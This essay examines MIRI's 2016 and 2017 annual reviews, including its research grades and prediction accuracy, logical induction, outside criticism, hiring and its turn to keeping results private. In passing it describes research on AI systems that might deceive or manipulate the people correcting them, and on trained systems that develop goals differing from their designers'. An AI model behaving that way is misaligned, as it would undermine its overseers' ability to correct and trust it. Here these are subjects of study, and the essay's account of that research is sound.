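# MIRI's "2016 in review" and "2017 in review": the stated goals and what became of them

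## What the two reviews are and who wrote them

*2016 in review* and *2017 in review* are annual reports of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are smarter than people to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, wrote both reports for MIRI's blog. *2016 in review* came out on 28 March 2017 and *2017 in review* on 28 November 2018. In each, he reviewed the year's research, hiring, outreach and fundraising, and compared part of it with what MIRI had said it would do.

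### MIRI and its people in early 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem instead, as MIRI recounted in a strategy post of January 2024. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning, and it made mathematical research its main business only in 2013. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January of that year, according to an independent chronology, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When Bourgon described MIRI as a research organisation in March 2017, research had been its main business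 for about four years.

Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director, having succeeded Luke Muehlhauser in mid-2015. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, welcomed the change on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In MIRI's August 2016 strategy post, Soares wrote that the aim was for the alignment problem to be solved, "whether it's MIRI solving it or some other group". Yudkowsky, one of the researchers, divided his time between technical problems and writing about alignment theory.

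At the start of 2015, MIRI's research team consisted of Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. During that year MIRI hired Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, and Soares moved to a non-research role. Bourgon counted six researchers at the end of the year.

Bourgon came from operations. He studied engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario and joined MIRI in 2012, and by 2016 only Yudkowsky had been there longer. MIRI announced Bourgon's promotion to chief operating officer on 30 March 2016. In the announcement, Soares credited him with contributing to nearly every system and piece of software MIRI used, including its fundraising infrastructure, and with coordinating its first research workshops. The new post made him second-in-command. He was to manage events, finances and the operations staff, and to assist Soares with strategy and outreach.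 In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president, a change MIRI piloted from February and made official in June. Soares called it largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for years.

Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's annual reviews of 2013 and 2014, and Bourgon took over with *2015 in review*.

### Two research agendas and five graded areas

From the middle of 2016 MIRI planned to split its research effort about evenly between two programmes.

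Agent foundations, the older programme, is mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained its purpose with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution using game trees and backtracking. Nobody can build the full tree for chess, so the solution was not a practical way to play, but it supplied the concepts needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar groundwork for general intelligence before anyone built such a system, because they thought testing would not be enough for a machine that might come up with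 plans its programmers had never imagined. They looked for problems that people could already make progress on, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular rather than on making machines cleverer, and that would be unsafe to hand over to an AI system.

The newer programme is named after a paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which MIRI shortens to AAMLS. It rests on the assumption that highly capable future systems will resemble the machine-learning systems of the day. Taylor and colleagues asked what design principles would keep such systems' behaviour in line with their operators' interests. They thought the two main difficulties were specifying the right objective and preventing bad behaviour when the objective does not quite match what the designers intended. The paper covers eight problems. One, which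 MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists as "inductive ambiguity identification", is how to train a system to notice and report the cases that its training has left unclear. MIRI had announced in May 2016 that Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of the team, would spend most of their time on this programme for at least a year.

The grades in the 2016 review do not follow the division into two programmes. They go to five research areas, most of which come from the older agenda's table of contents:

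- Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction: how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has neither proved nor refuted, and how an agent can learn about a world of which it is itself a part.
- Decision theory: how an agent should work out what would follow from each option open to it, including the options it will not take, so that it can choose the best.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason reliably about, and come to trust, a successor more intelligent than itself.
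- Error tolerance: how to design systems that stay safe and correctable when their makers have made mistakes, and that have no incentive to deceive or manipulate the people correcting them.
- Value specification: how to state what a system should aim at, or have it learn this.

MIRI filed most of its AAMLS work under error tolerance and value specification, according to a footnote in its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). The work fit those two areas only loosely, but their grades are the closest the reviews come to grading the newer AAMLS programme.

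### How the posts are built

In MIRI's *2016 in review*, Bourgon graded each research area in words for 2015 and 2016, on a scale from "limited" to "sizable", with the prediction in brackets beside the 2016 grade. A few paragraphs on the year's results follow, then lists of other activities, including a month-long colloquium that MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, workshops, conference papers, new administrative staff and press coverage. A long section on fundraising breaks down donations by source and by size of donor, but the review has no similar breakdown of MIRI's spending.

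The closing part, "Going Forward", is the most useful for checking whether MIRI did what it said it would. Bourgon listed seven goals there, three left over from the summer of 2015 and four from the August 2016 strategy post, and said where MIRI stood on each.

| Goal | Date set | Position in March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A core research team of roughly ten | Mid-2015 | Seven in post; Bourgon expected ten within three to four months |
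| One or two full-time type theorists | Mid-2015 | On hold for at least six months |
| Public feedback on the research from independent researchers | Mid-2015 | Reviews had appeared in September 2016, most of them "quite critical" |
| Technical research on both agendas | August 2016 | Still the top priority, with some headway on AAMLS |
| Overviews of the alignment problem for readers outside MIRI | August 2016 | Much material in draft and a long edit ahead; now somewhat more important |
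| Events for academic audiences | August 2016 | Three machine-learning workshops since the goal was set; now less important |
| Writing up a backlog of results | August 2016 | The paper on logical induction was out and others were on the way; now less important |

Type theory is a branch of logic that underlies some of the software mathematicians use to check proofs, and MIRI wanted specialists to build tools with it. The critical reviews came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was considering further support for MIRI.

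*2015 in review* ends in much the same way. Bourgon listed five operational goals from the summer of 2015, three of which he carried over into the next review. The other two were a programme for visiting scholars, which had turned into the 2016 colloquium, and publishing in more prestigious venues, on which he judged MIRI's progress to be "moderate (but not great)".

In MIRI's *2017 in review*, Bourgon kept the comparison of research grades with predictions, but changed the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and used new names for most of the research areas. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains how the old and new names correspond. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models". Most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification went into a single area, "robust delegation". A new area, "subsystem alignment", concerns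 the danger that an AI system will contain parts with goals of their own. Bourgon also added a comparison of the year's spending with the budget.

But he did not go back to the seven goals, and the post gives only some of their outcomes, in scattered places. He reported that MIRI had cut back its work on AAMLS, named five new research staff, and listed many essays on alignment and strategy. He did not mention the type theorists or say whether the team had reached ten. Readers had to piece that together from other posts.

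### Who set the goals, and who read about them

Soares set most of the goals. He wrote the August 2016 strategy post, which ranked three priorities: technical progress, a larger team, and closer ties to other researchers. He also made the research predictions for 2015, 2016 and 2017. Soares handed administrative work over to Bourgon but still set the organisation's strategy, as MIRI said in April 2017.

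Bourgon reported evaluations of research progress that came from Soares and Garrabrant, as MIRI stated when Garrabrant took over the predictions in 2018. Before then, Soares, who was Bourgon's superior, both set the research targets and helped judge whether MIRI had hit them. Bourgon himself managed the finances and operations he described. These arrangements are not unusual for an annual report, but they give readers no independent check.

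Bourgon also wrote the posts with donors in mind. He thanked them at length and named the largest. His acknowledgements for the 2016 review include Colm Ó Riain, MIRI's development specialist (a fundraiser). By the dates in Timelines, the 2017 review went up two days into MIRI's 2018 fundraiser, which opened on 26 November, and Bourgon ended it by pointing readers to the fundraising post. At least one adviser to donors used the 2017 review. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) cites it in assessing whether MIRI had moved towards machine learning, as it had announced in 2016. The adviser had thought the move a mistake, and concluded from MIRI's output that the change had been smaller than expected.

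Both posts are cheerful, and writing for donors gave Bourgon a reason to flatter MIRI, but he also included bad news. In the 2016 review he reported that MIRI's largest institutional funder had serious reservations about its main research programme, and that two of the five areas had gone worse than planned.

### Late reviews, and the end of the series

MIRI published its review of 2016 just under three months after the end of the year. *2015 in review* had taken about seven months, and MIRI still listed it as news in its August 2016 newsletter. *2017 in review* took almost eleven, and Bourgon apologised for the delay. One of the main reasons, he wrote, was that a list of the year's activities would have been much less informative if he could not cite MIRI's 2018 research update, which explained the thinking behind work that MIRI had begun in 2017. Soares published that update on 22 November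 2018, six days before the review.

This is a fair reason for holding back the part about the new research, most of which MIRI was keeping private, but a weaker reason for holding back the rest. Readers could understand the hires, donations and spending without a research update, and MIRI had already published its 2017 grades in its plans for 2018.

Bourgon promised the next review for the first quarter of 2019. *2018 in review* appeared on 31 May, two months after that quarter ended. It includes grades for 2018, but MIRI declined to register predictions for 2019, saying it could not tell in advance which results it would make public.

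It seems to have been the last of the series. The closest thing to a review of 2019 is the fundraising post that MIRI (2019) published that December, in which Bourgon gave figures for hiring and the budget, and Soares gave his impression of how the research was going, without grades. The next account of a full year is Bourgon's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020), published on 21 December 2020, which also has no grades. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) introduced it as the post in which he "reviews our past year", so it evidently served as an annual review. In the 2020 post, Bourgon cited the December 2019 fundraiser when he looked back at the state of the 2017 research, which suggests that there was no *2019 in review*. MIRI's blog listings for the months after December 2020 show no further "in review" post.

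MIRI published its next strategy update more than three years later, in January 2024, and in it named the December 2020 post as the previous one. It then published an end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), and its yearly post for 2025 was an appeal for funds (MIRI, 2025).

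## Research: the progress predicted and the progress reported

MIRI explained in a note to its 2017 strategy post that it graded each research area by its largest technical result of the year, so ten modest results in decision theory would earn the same grade as one. A 1 means "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". The grades also can't be added together, so three 1s are not equivalent to a 3.

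When Soares and Garrabrant made and judged the predictions, they counted work that MIRI had not yet written up but left out work that it did not expect to make public soon. Outsiders therefore could not always check a high grade, and the grades would not reflect a breakthrough that MIRI kept private.

The table gives the grade MIRI reported for each year, with its prediction in brackets.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
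|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

### How good the predictions were

Eight of Soares's fifteen predictions were exactly right, and the mean miss was 0.93 of a grade. Three of the eight were for decision theory, where Soares predicted and MIRI reported a 3 every year. For 2016 and 2017, repeating the previous year's grade would have been more accurate on average than his predictions. It would have got the same number exactly right, five of ten, with a mean miss of 0.7 instead of 1.0.

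Soares's predictions partly reflected MIRI's plans. MIRI based those for 2017 on how many hours it meant to put into each area as well as on how hard the problems looked. For 2016, Soares predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection because MIRI had decided to work on it less. MIRI had seen no major advance there since about 2012 and thought it needed other tools first. Then logical induction, the framework Garrabrant developed that year, solved several of the outstanding problems, and the area earned a 4. Soares predicted another 1 for 2017, and the area earned another 4.

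In 2016, MIRI made less progress than it expected on error tolerance and value specification, which it had planned to give more attention. It attributed this partly to how preliminary the work was and partly to the time its researchers had spent writing up results and proposals during much of the middle and end of the year. Soares called that one of MIRI's main errors of 2016. Progress on error tolerance had also fallen short in 2015, when Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought or might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty.

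Much of this is hard to see under the new labels of March 2018. The grade for robust delegation, which covers most of the last three rows of the table, equals the highest grade among those rows in every year. In 2016 MIRI missed by three grades on Vingean reflection, two on error tolerance and one on value specification. Under the merged label, this becomes a single miss of one grade, because the highest prediction was 3 and the highest result was 4. Over the three years, six of the nine predictions under the merged labels were exact, and the mean miss was 0.67 grades.

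MIRI itself warned in the March 2018 post that the merged labels made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were, and it also printed the grades under the old labels. Bourgon used only the new labels in the 2017 review. He referred readers to the March post for the change in terminology but did not repeat the warning.

The 2017 review also seems to misprint the 2016 prediction for embedded world-models. It gives the prediction as 3, but it was "sizable" in the 2016 review and 5 in the two posts between the reviews. The error makes Soares's forecast look worse than it was.

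### Logical induction

Both 5s in the table come mainly from work on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for doubt about mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. So a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

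In late 2015 MIRI split the problem into two requirements for a good reasoner. The first was to respect known logical relations, so if two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should sum to at most 1, even when the reasoner can't evaluate either claim. The second was to respect observed patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi, the reasoner should expect 8s and 3s to be equally common. MIRI found an algorithm for each requirement. The two methods seemed incompatible, but logical induction met both requirements at once.

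The framework treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on some day, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems, which gradually show what the shares are worth.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited to some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues called a reasoner a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. "Efficiently computable" means the time needed to work out the trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

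The restriction to efficient traders is the important part. An old argument holds that a rational person's probabilities must obey the usual laws, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so by this argument a rational person must know all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues required protection only against bookmakers with limited computing power.

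They proved that a computer program can meet this standard. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader sees nothing worth buying or selling. It combines more and more traders into one as the days go by, and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader cannot profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later paper on the framework, states that such a program exists for any process of deduction.

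The digits of pi show how the market forces good beliefs. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for digits too far out for anyone to compute in time. A trader could keep selling shares, waiting for earlier bets to settle to limit its risk. About nine in ten shares would turn out worthless, so the trader would go on making an average of about 40 cents a share forever. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so its price must settle near 10 cents. If there were an efficient way to predict the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect those predictions.

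Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and showed that ten more followed. Those ten are the best evidence that the definition captures something real about good reasoning. No reasoner could have all seventeen, because some of them conflict. For example, a logical inductor that sees more and more instances of a general law will not always approach certainty about the law. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found a related conflict, in that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic give values that no program can compute.

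Logical induction helped with Vingean reflection because it allows trust without proof. An agent that builds a successor would like to know that the successor's conclusions will be true. If both rely on the same system of proof, Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of this, because a system that could prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" for every statement could prove every statement, including the false ones. A logical inductor does not need such a proof. It learns from experience to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. It also becomes nearly certain that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any computable length of proof, though it never becomes certain that they are consistent in general.

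Garrabrant and colleagues called their logical induction algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to choose which questions to use it on. Its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so they guarantee very little about the probabilities it assigns on any particular day.

### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside review of this research, in 2016, while deciding on a grant. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it thought especially noteworthy. The review involved four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Four of the results were in papers, and two advisers and one or two of the outside academics read each paper. The fifth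 was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, assessed it, after an in-person presentation.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one exception. Open Philanthropy said the total output was what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations. More tentatively, it concluded that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

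The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to reason about its own proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One internal reviewer thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This reviewer expected the problem to hardly matter for future AI systems, because they would reason by rules of thumb.

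MIRI's own grades for 2015 show the opposite pattern. It gave a 3 to Vingean reflection, where the leading result that year was the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. It gave a 5 to logical uncertainty, mainly for dividing the problem into two subproblems. The reviewers thought little of the two papers that describe this division, and one wrote that the second added very little to existing knowledge.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of that review. He wrote that neither paper was compelling on its own, and that MIRI cared about them because the two methods clashed and the attempt to reconcile them had led to logical induction. I find this a reasonable defence of the research.

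 It is a weaker defence of the grade, because the reconciliation came in 2016 and earned MIRI a second 5.

Soares also conceded that one paper lacked natural examples and that the proofs in another were "a bit lax", so Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of the proofs. When a reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a simpler standard algorithm, he defended the choice, since the paper describes a case designed to make that algorithm fail. Another reviewer complained of exponential running times, and he answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable, so he counted a computable one as progress.

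He had also sent Open Philanthropy his odds for the reviews before they began. He correctly expected mostly lukewarm opinions, but he gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, less than he gave two of the other three. He thought the deeper disagreement was about AI itself, and that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a system whose reasoning nobody understands in principle, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of system is built first.

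In 2017 Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the review, gave his own estimate of about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and few AI researchers had taken up MIRI's approach. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways people approve of, which might leave little for MIRI's theory to add. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because hardly anyone else would do it, and thought MIRI was about the right size for that. Soares replied that probability theory had proved useful for understanding machine learning, and that he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

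Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists the reasons for a much larger grant, the first being that a machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction work and thought very highly of it. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as outstanding in the field and interested in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being of great value was much more robust. The researcher's opinion supports MIRI's high grade for 2016 better than anything in MIRI's own annual reviews, but it is only one anonymous opinion.

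### What lasted

For 2018 Garrabrant predicted a 3 for decision theory and embedded world-models, and a 2 for robust delegation, subsystem alignment and a new category called "other". He reported a 2 for decision theory, subsystem alignment and "other", and a 1 for embedded world-models and robust delegation. No area beat its prediction, but the grades cover only published work. MIRI by then kept new results private by default, and had held back more than he expected. It warned readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress. Embedded world-models would have got a 2 if Garrabrant had counted one result in 2018, when it was written up, instead of 2017, when MIRI produced it. MIRI made no predictions for 2019.

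Two pieces of writing from this period had more lasting influence than the grades suggest. One of them, "Embedded Agency" by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, presents the agent foundations programme as several approaches to one difficulty: nobody knows how to describe good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Textbook models usually place the agent outside its environment, like a player at a game console. A real agent is smaller than the world it has to model, and the world can change it. MIRI called "Embedded Agency" its biggest agent foundations publication of 2018 and listed it under "other", which got a 2.

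"Risks from Learned Optimization" was still forthcoming when MIRI reviewed 2018. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. It describes how training could produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and how that goal could differ from the one its designers trained it on. Its working title was "The Inner Alignment Problem", a phrase alignment researchers still use. MIRI gave subsystem alignment a 2 for the year, largely because of this work.

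A scale based on the largest technical result was likely to undervalue such writing. Before Open Philanthropy's review, Yudkowsky had told the organization that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity". Soares published Yudkowsky's comments with his own.

Logical induction has remained a tool for theorists. In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, adapted its methods to predict sequences unrelated to logic. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites *Logical Induction*. The reflective oracles in its title are another MIRI idea, published in 2015, that lets agents reason about equally powerful agents without paradox.

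Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommended logical induction to mathematicians as a tool for studying programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots do cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor. But FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, and an agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it finds one. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the program cooperating and revise it as deduction continues.

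Levine also drew on MIRI's decision theory, the area that got a 3 every year from 2015 to 2017. Andrew Critch had studied versions of FairBot that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, in work that MIRI counted towards 2015. Levine's first open problem is how long that search has to be before two copies cooperate.

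## Strategy and staff: the planned team and the turn to unpublished work

### What became of the seven goals

MIRI wanted a bigger research team. In its 2016 review, Bourgon expected the team to grow from seven fellows to ten by late July 2017.

Three days after the review, MIRI announced two new research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists them with Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as four new full-time researchers, and also announces that Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor were leaving. These changes took MIRI from seven researchers to nine, one short of its target of ten at the deadline.

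That December MIRI (2017) introduced its first two software engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. They brought the research staff to about eleven, which fits the totals MIRI gave two years later. About nine of these were fellows, so MIRI ended 2017 close to its original goal of "roughly ten" with or without the engineers. MIRI blamed high turnover for adding fewer people than it had budgeted for.

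Bourgon did not mention the postponed type theorist job in either of the next two reviews. An intern, Jack Gallagher, did some work on type theory in the meantime. MIRI later wrote much of its new code in Haskell, a programming language with a strong type system, and in 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. Kmett worked on making programming languages both efficient and highly reliable, a project related to the 2015 goal but different from it.

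MIRI had given overviews of the alignment problem a higher priority, and it published a lot for general readers in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, about when an individual can hope to do better than existing institutions, and several essays on AI risk. The systematic account of MIRI's strategic views came more slowly. In April 2017 MIRI said it was writing one that would cover guidelines for AI projects and the reasons to think alignment is difficult. In December it published an outline in eight steps and admitted that it had not yet written up much of its thinking in detail. Writing up its background views was still one of its main activities in 2021 and 2022.

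MIRI hosted fewer research workshops in 2017 and held more internal retreats instead. It hosted three workshops that year, compared with six in 2016 plus another three during its 2016 colloquium with the Future of Humanity Institute.

Writing papers had also become a lower priority, because Soares regarded the time spent on it in 2016 as a mistake. He said so that October in a public question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI, 2016). He thought the logical induction paper and the AAMLS agenda were both important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and written it faster. His other candidate for the year's biggest mistake was that he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly to Open Philanthropy, because he overestimated how many concepts the two sides shared. MIRI acted on the first mistake, although writing less makes the second harder to fix, since it gives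 outsiders fewer chances to learn MIRI's concepts.

### The strategy update of April 2017

On 30 April 2017, MIRI published the post Bourgon had promised on its changed priorities. MIRI's senior staff now thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. They gave four reasons: AI research was more exciting and better funded, which would draw in talented people; leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI; these groups looked more clearly profitable; and more researchers were willing to discuss AGI.

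The fourth reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Within a few months it had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. It used existing techniques, so MIRI lowered its estimate of how many new ideas AI would need to rival people in other areas. This seems the strongest of the four reasons, because the others are mainly about money and attention, and AI had attracted both before without getting close to AGI.

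MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another about when AGI would arrive. They had become only moderately more inclined to expect it before 2035, and their combined estimate still gave a "medium-to-high probability" to there being no AGI by then. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AGI may or may not arrive in the roughly eight years that remain, but MIRI was right to raise its estimate of the chance that it would arrive before 2035.

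MIRI drew two conclusions about what would follow if AGI came soon. First, there would be less time for important new organisations to appear, so relations with existing ones mattered more. MIRI would therefore concentrate on exchanging views with OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and was already working on a research project with DeepMind. Second, AGI would be more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time, which changed what research was likely to produce useful results soon enough.

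MIRI also planned to explore new safety research, but could not yet judge how this research related to AI capabilities. MIRI would keep the work private "at least through late 2017", partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI faster and partly so that researchers would not have to weigh the dangers of every new result. In the autumn it would decide how much to continue and whether to make any of it public.

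### The end of the machine-learning agenda

After the April post, MIRI did less work on AAMLS, its agenda for systems like those of the time, although a reader of the post might have expected it to do more.

Taylor had argued for the agenda at the October 2016 session, when a questioner asked why MIRI, which tried to do what other AI researchers would not, was moving into machine learning. She replied that the problems she had chosen were neglected, and that others might get to them only much later. Work that would help if AGI came soon was especially scarce, she argued, because there would be less safety research in total in that case. She added that machine-learning systems were easier to think about because they were concrete. She said she would find it hard to think about alignment without considering how feedback might train a system to do good things, and she hoped the agenda would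 yield theoretical tools for the rest of the problem.

MIRI planned for half its research team to spend most of its time on AAMLS for at least a year from May 2016. In September it hired Ryan Carey as an assistant research fellow to support Taylor, and in October Bourgon hoped that, after Demski and another theorist, the next couple of hires would also be for machine learning. But by April 2017 Taylor was working with Eisenstat and Garrabrant on a different question: how an idealised method of prediction could give rise to parts with goals of their own. MIRI thought this did not fit well into any of the older agenda's research areas, though it was closest to naturalized induction. By late July, Taylor and LaVictoire had left.

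In MIRI's 2017 review, Bourgon wrote that AAMLS had proved "less obviously tractable" than the other agendas. In the section on spending, he wrote that the researchers who had worked on it had moved on to other projects on good terms. He did not connect the two statements. The departures alone could have ended the programme, since it depended on very few people and Taylor had designed it. A year was also a short trial for problems that MIRI had called "very preliminary", so the programme's end is weak evidence that the problems were too hard.

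### Keeping results private by default

MIRI did not go back to publishing at the end of 2017. Bourgon wrote in the 2017 review that MIRI had been "increasingly adopting" a policy of not disclosing results since early that year. In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would now stay inside MIRI by default. MIRI would release them only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. The April 2017 plan had applied to one exploratory programme, while the new rule covered most of MIRI's research.

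Soares's case starts from "deconfusion", his term for getting to the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. He thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and that MIRI's job was to clear this up.

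He argued that such half-finished work is of little use to others. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Few machine-learning researchers used logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

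Soares also argued that publishing could be dangerous. Some insights make a system safer without making it more capable, and he compared these to interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not speed up the calculation. Others may be more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, so Soares favoured long delays before releasing anything.

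Soares gave most weight to the policy's effect on the researchers themselves. Many of them, including him, held back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares expected the policy to speed up research significantly overall. The evidence was the researchers' own impressions, which don't show whether their results improved.

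Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and that outsiders would lose the benefit of its ideas. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but it now had more money, after the large donations of 2017, and regarded outreach as a job for others. He also conceded that the danger argument mattered less if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence AI capabilities, but he said MIRI was too uncertain about timing to choose a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. MIRI had said in 2017 that AGI was likely to come sooner than it had thought, and AI's progress since then makes the danger argument look weaker.

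### The objections

The policy was awkward for potential donors. In December 2017, an adviser who published yearly comparisons of AI safety charities had already complained that MIRI was leaving too much of its work in forum posts, where outsiders would struggle to evaluate it. A year later, the adviser found that MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018 except a few introductions and explanations.

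The adviser did not want donors to push researchers into releasing dangerous ideas, and thought MIRI was in a position where secrecy might be necessary. But donors could not just take MIRI's word for it, since an organisation might instead publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Hiding the best work could also make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

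As a possible remedy, the adviser considered having major donors read the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones. This seems the most practical answer, because it would protect the ideas while giving donors some check on the work. The adviser knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

Researchers raised other concerns on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, which linked to Soares's update. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who would make the important breakthroughs might still be students, who learned the subject from MIRI's published work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, did not want to spend years duplicating what MIRI already knew, though he thought the policy might still be right.

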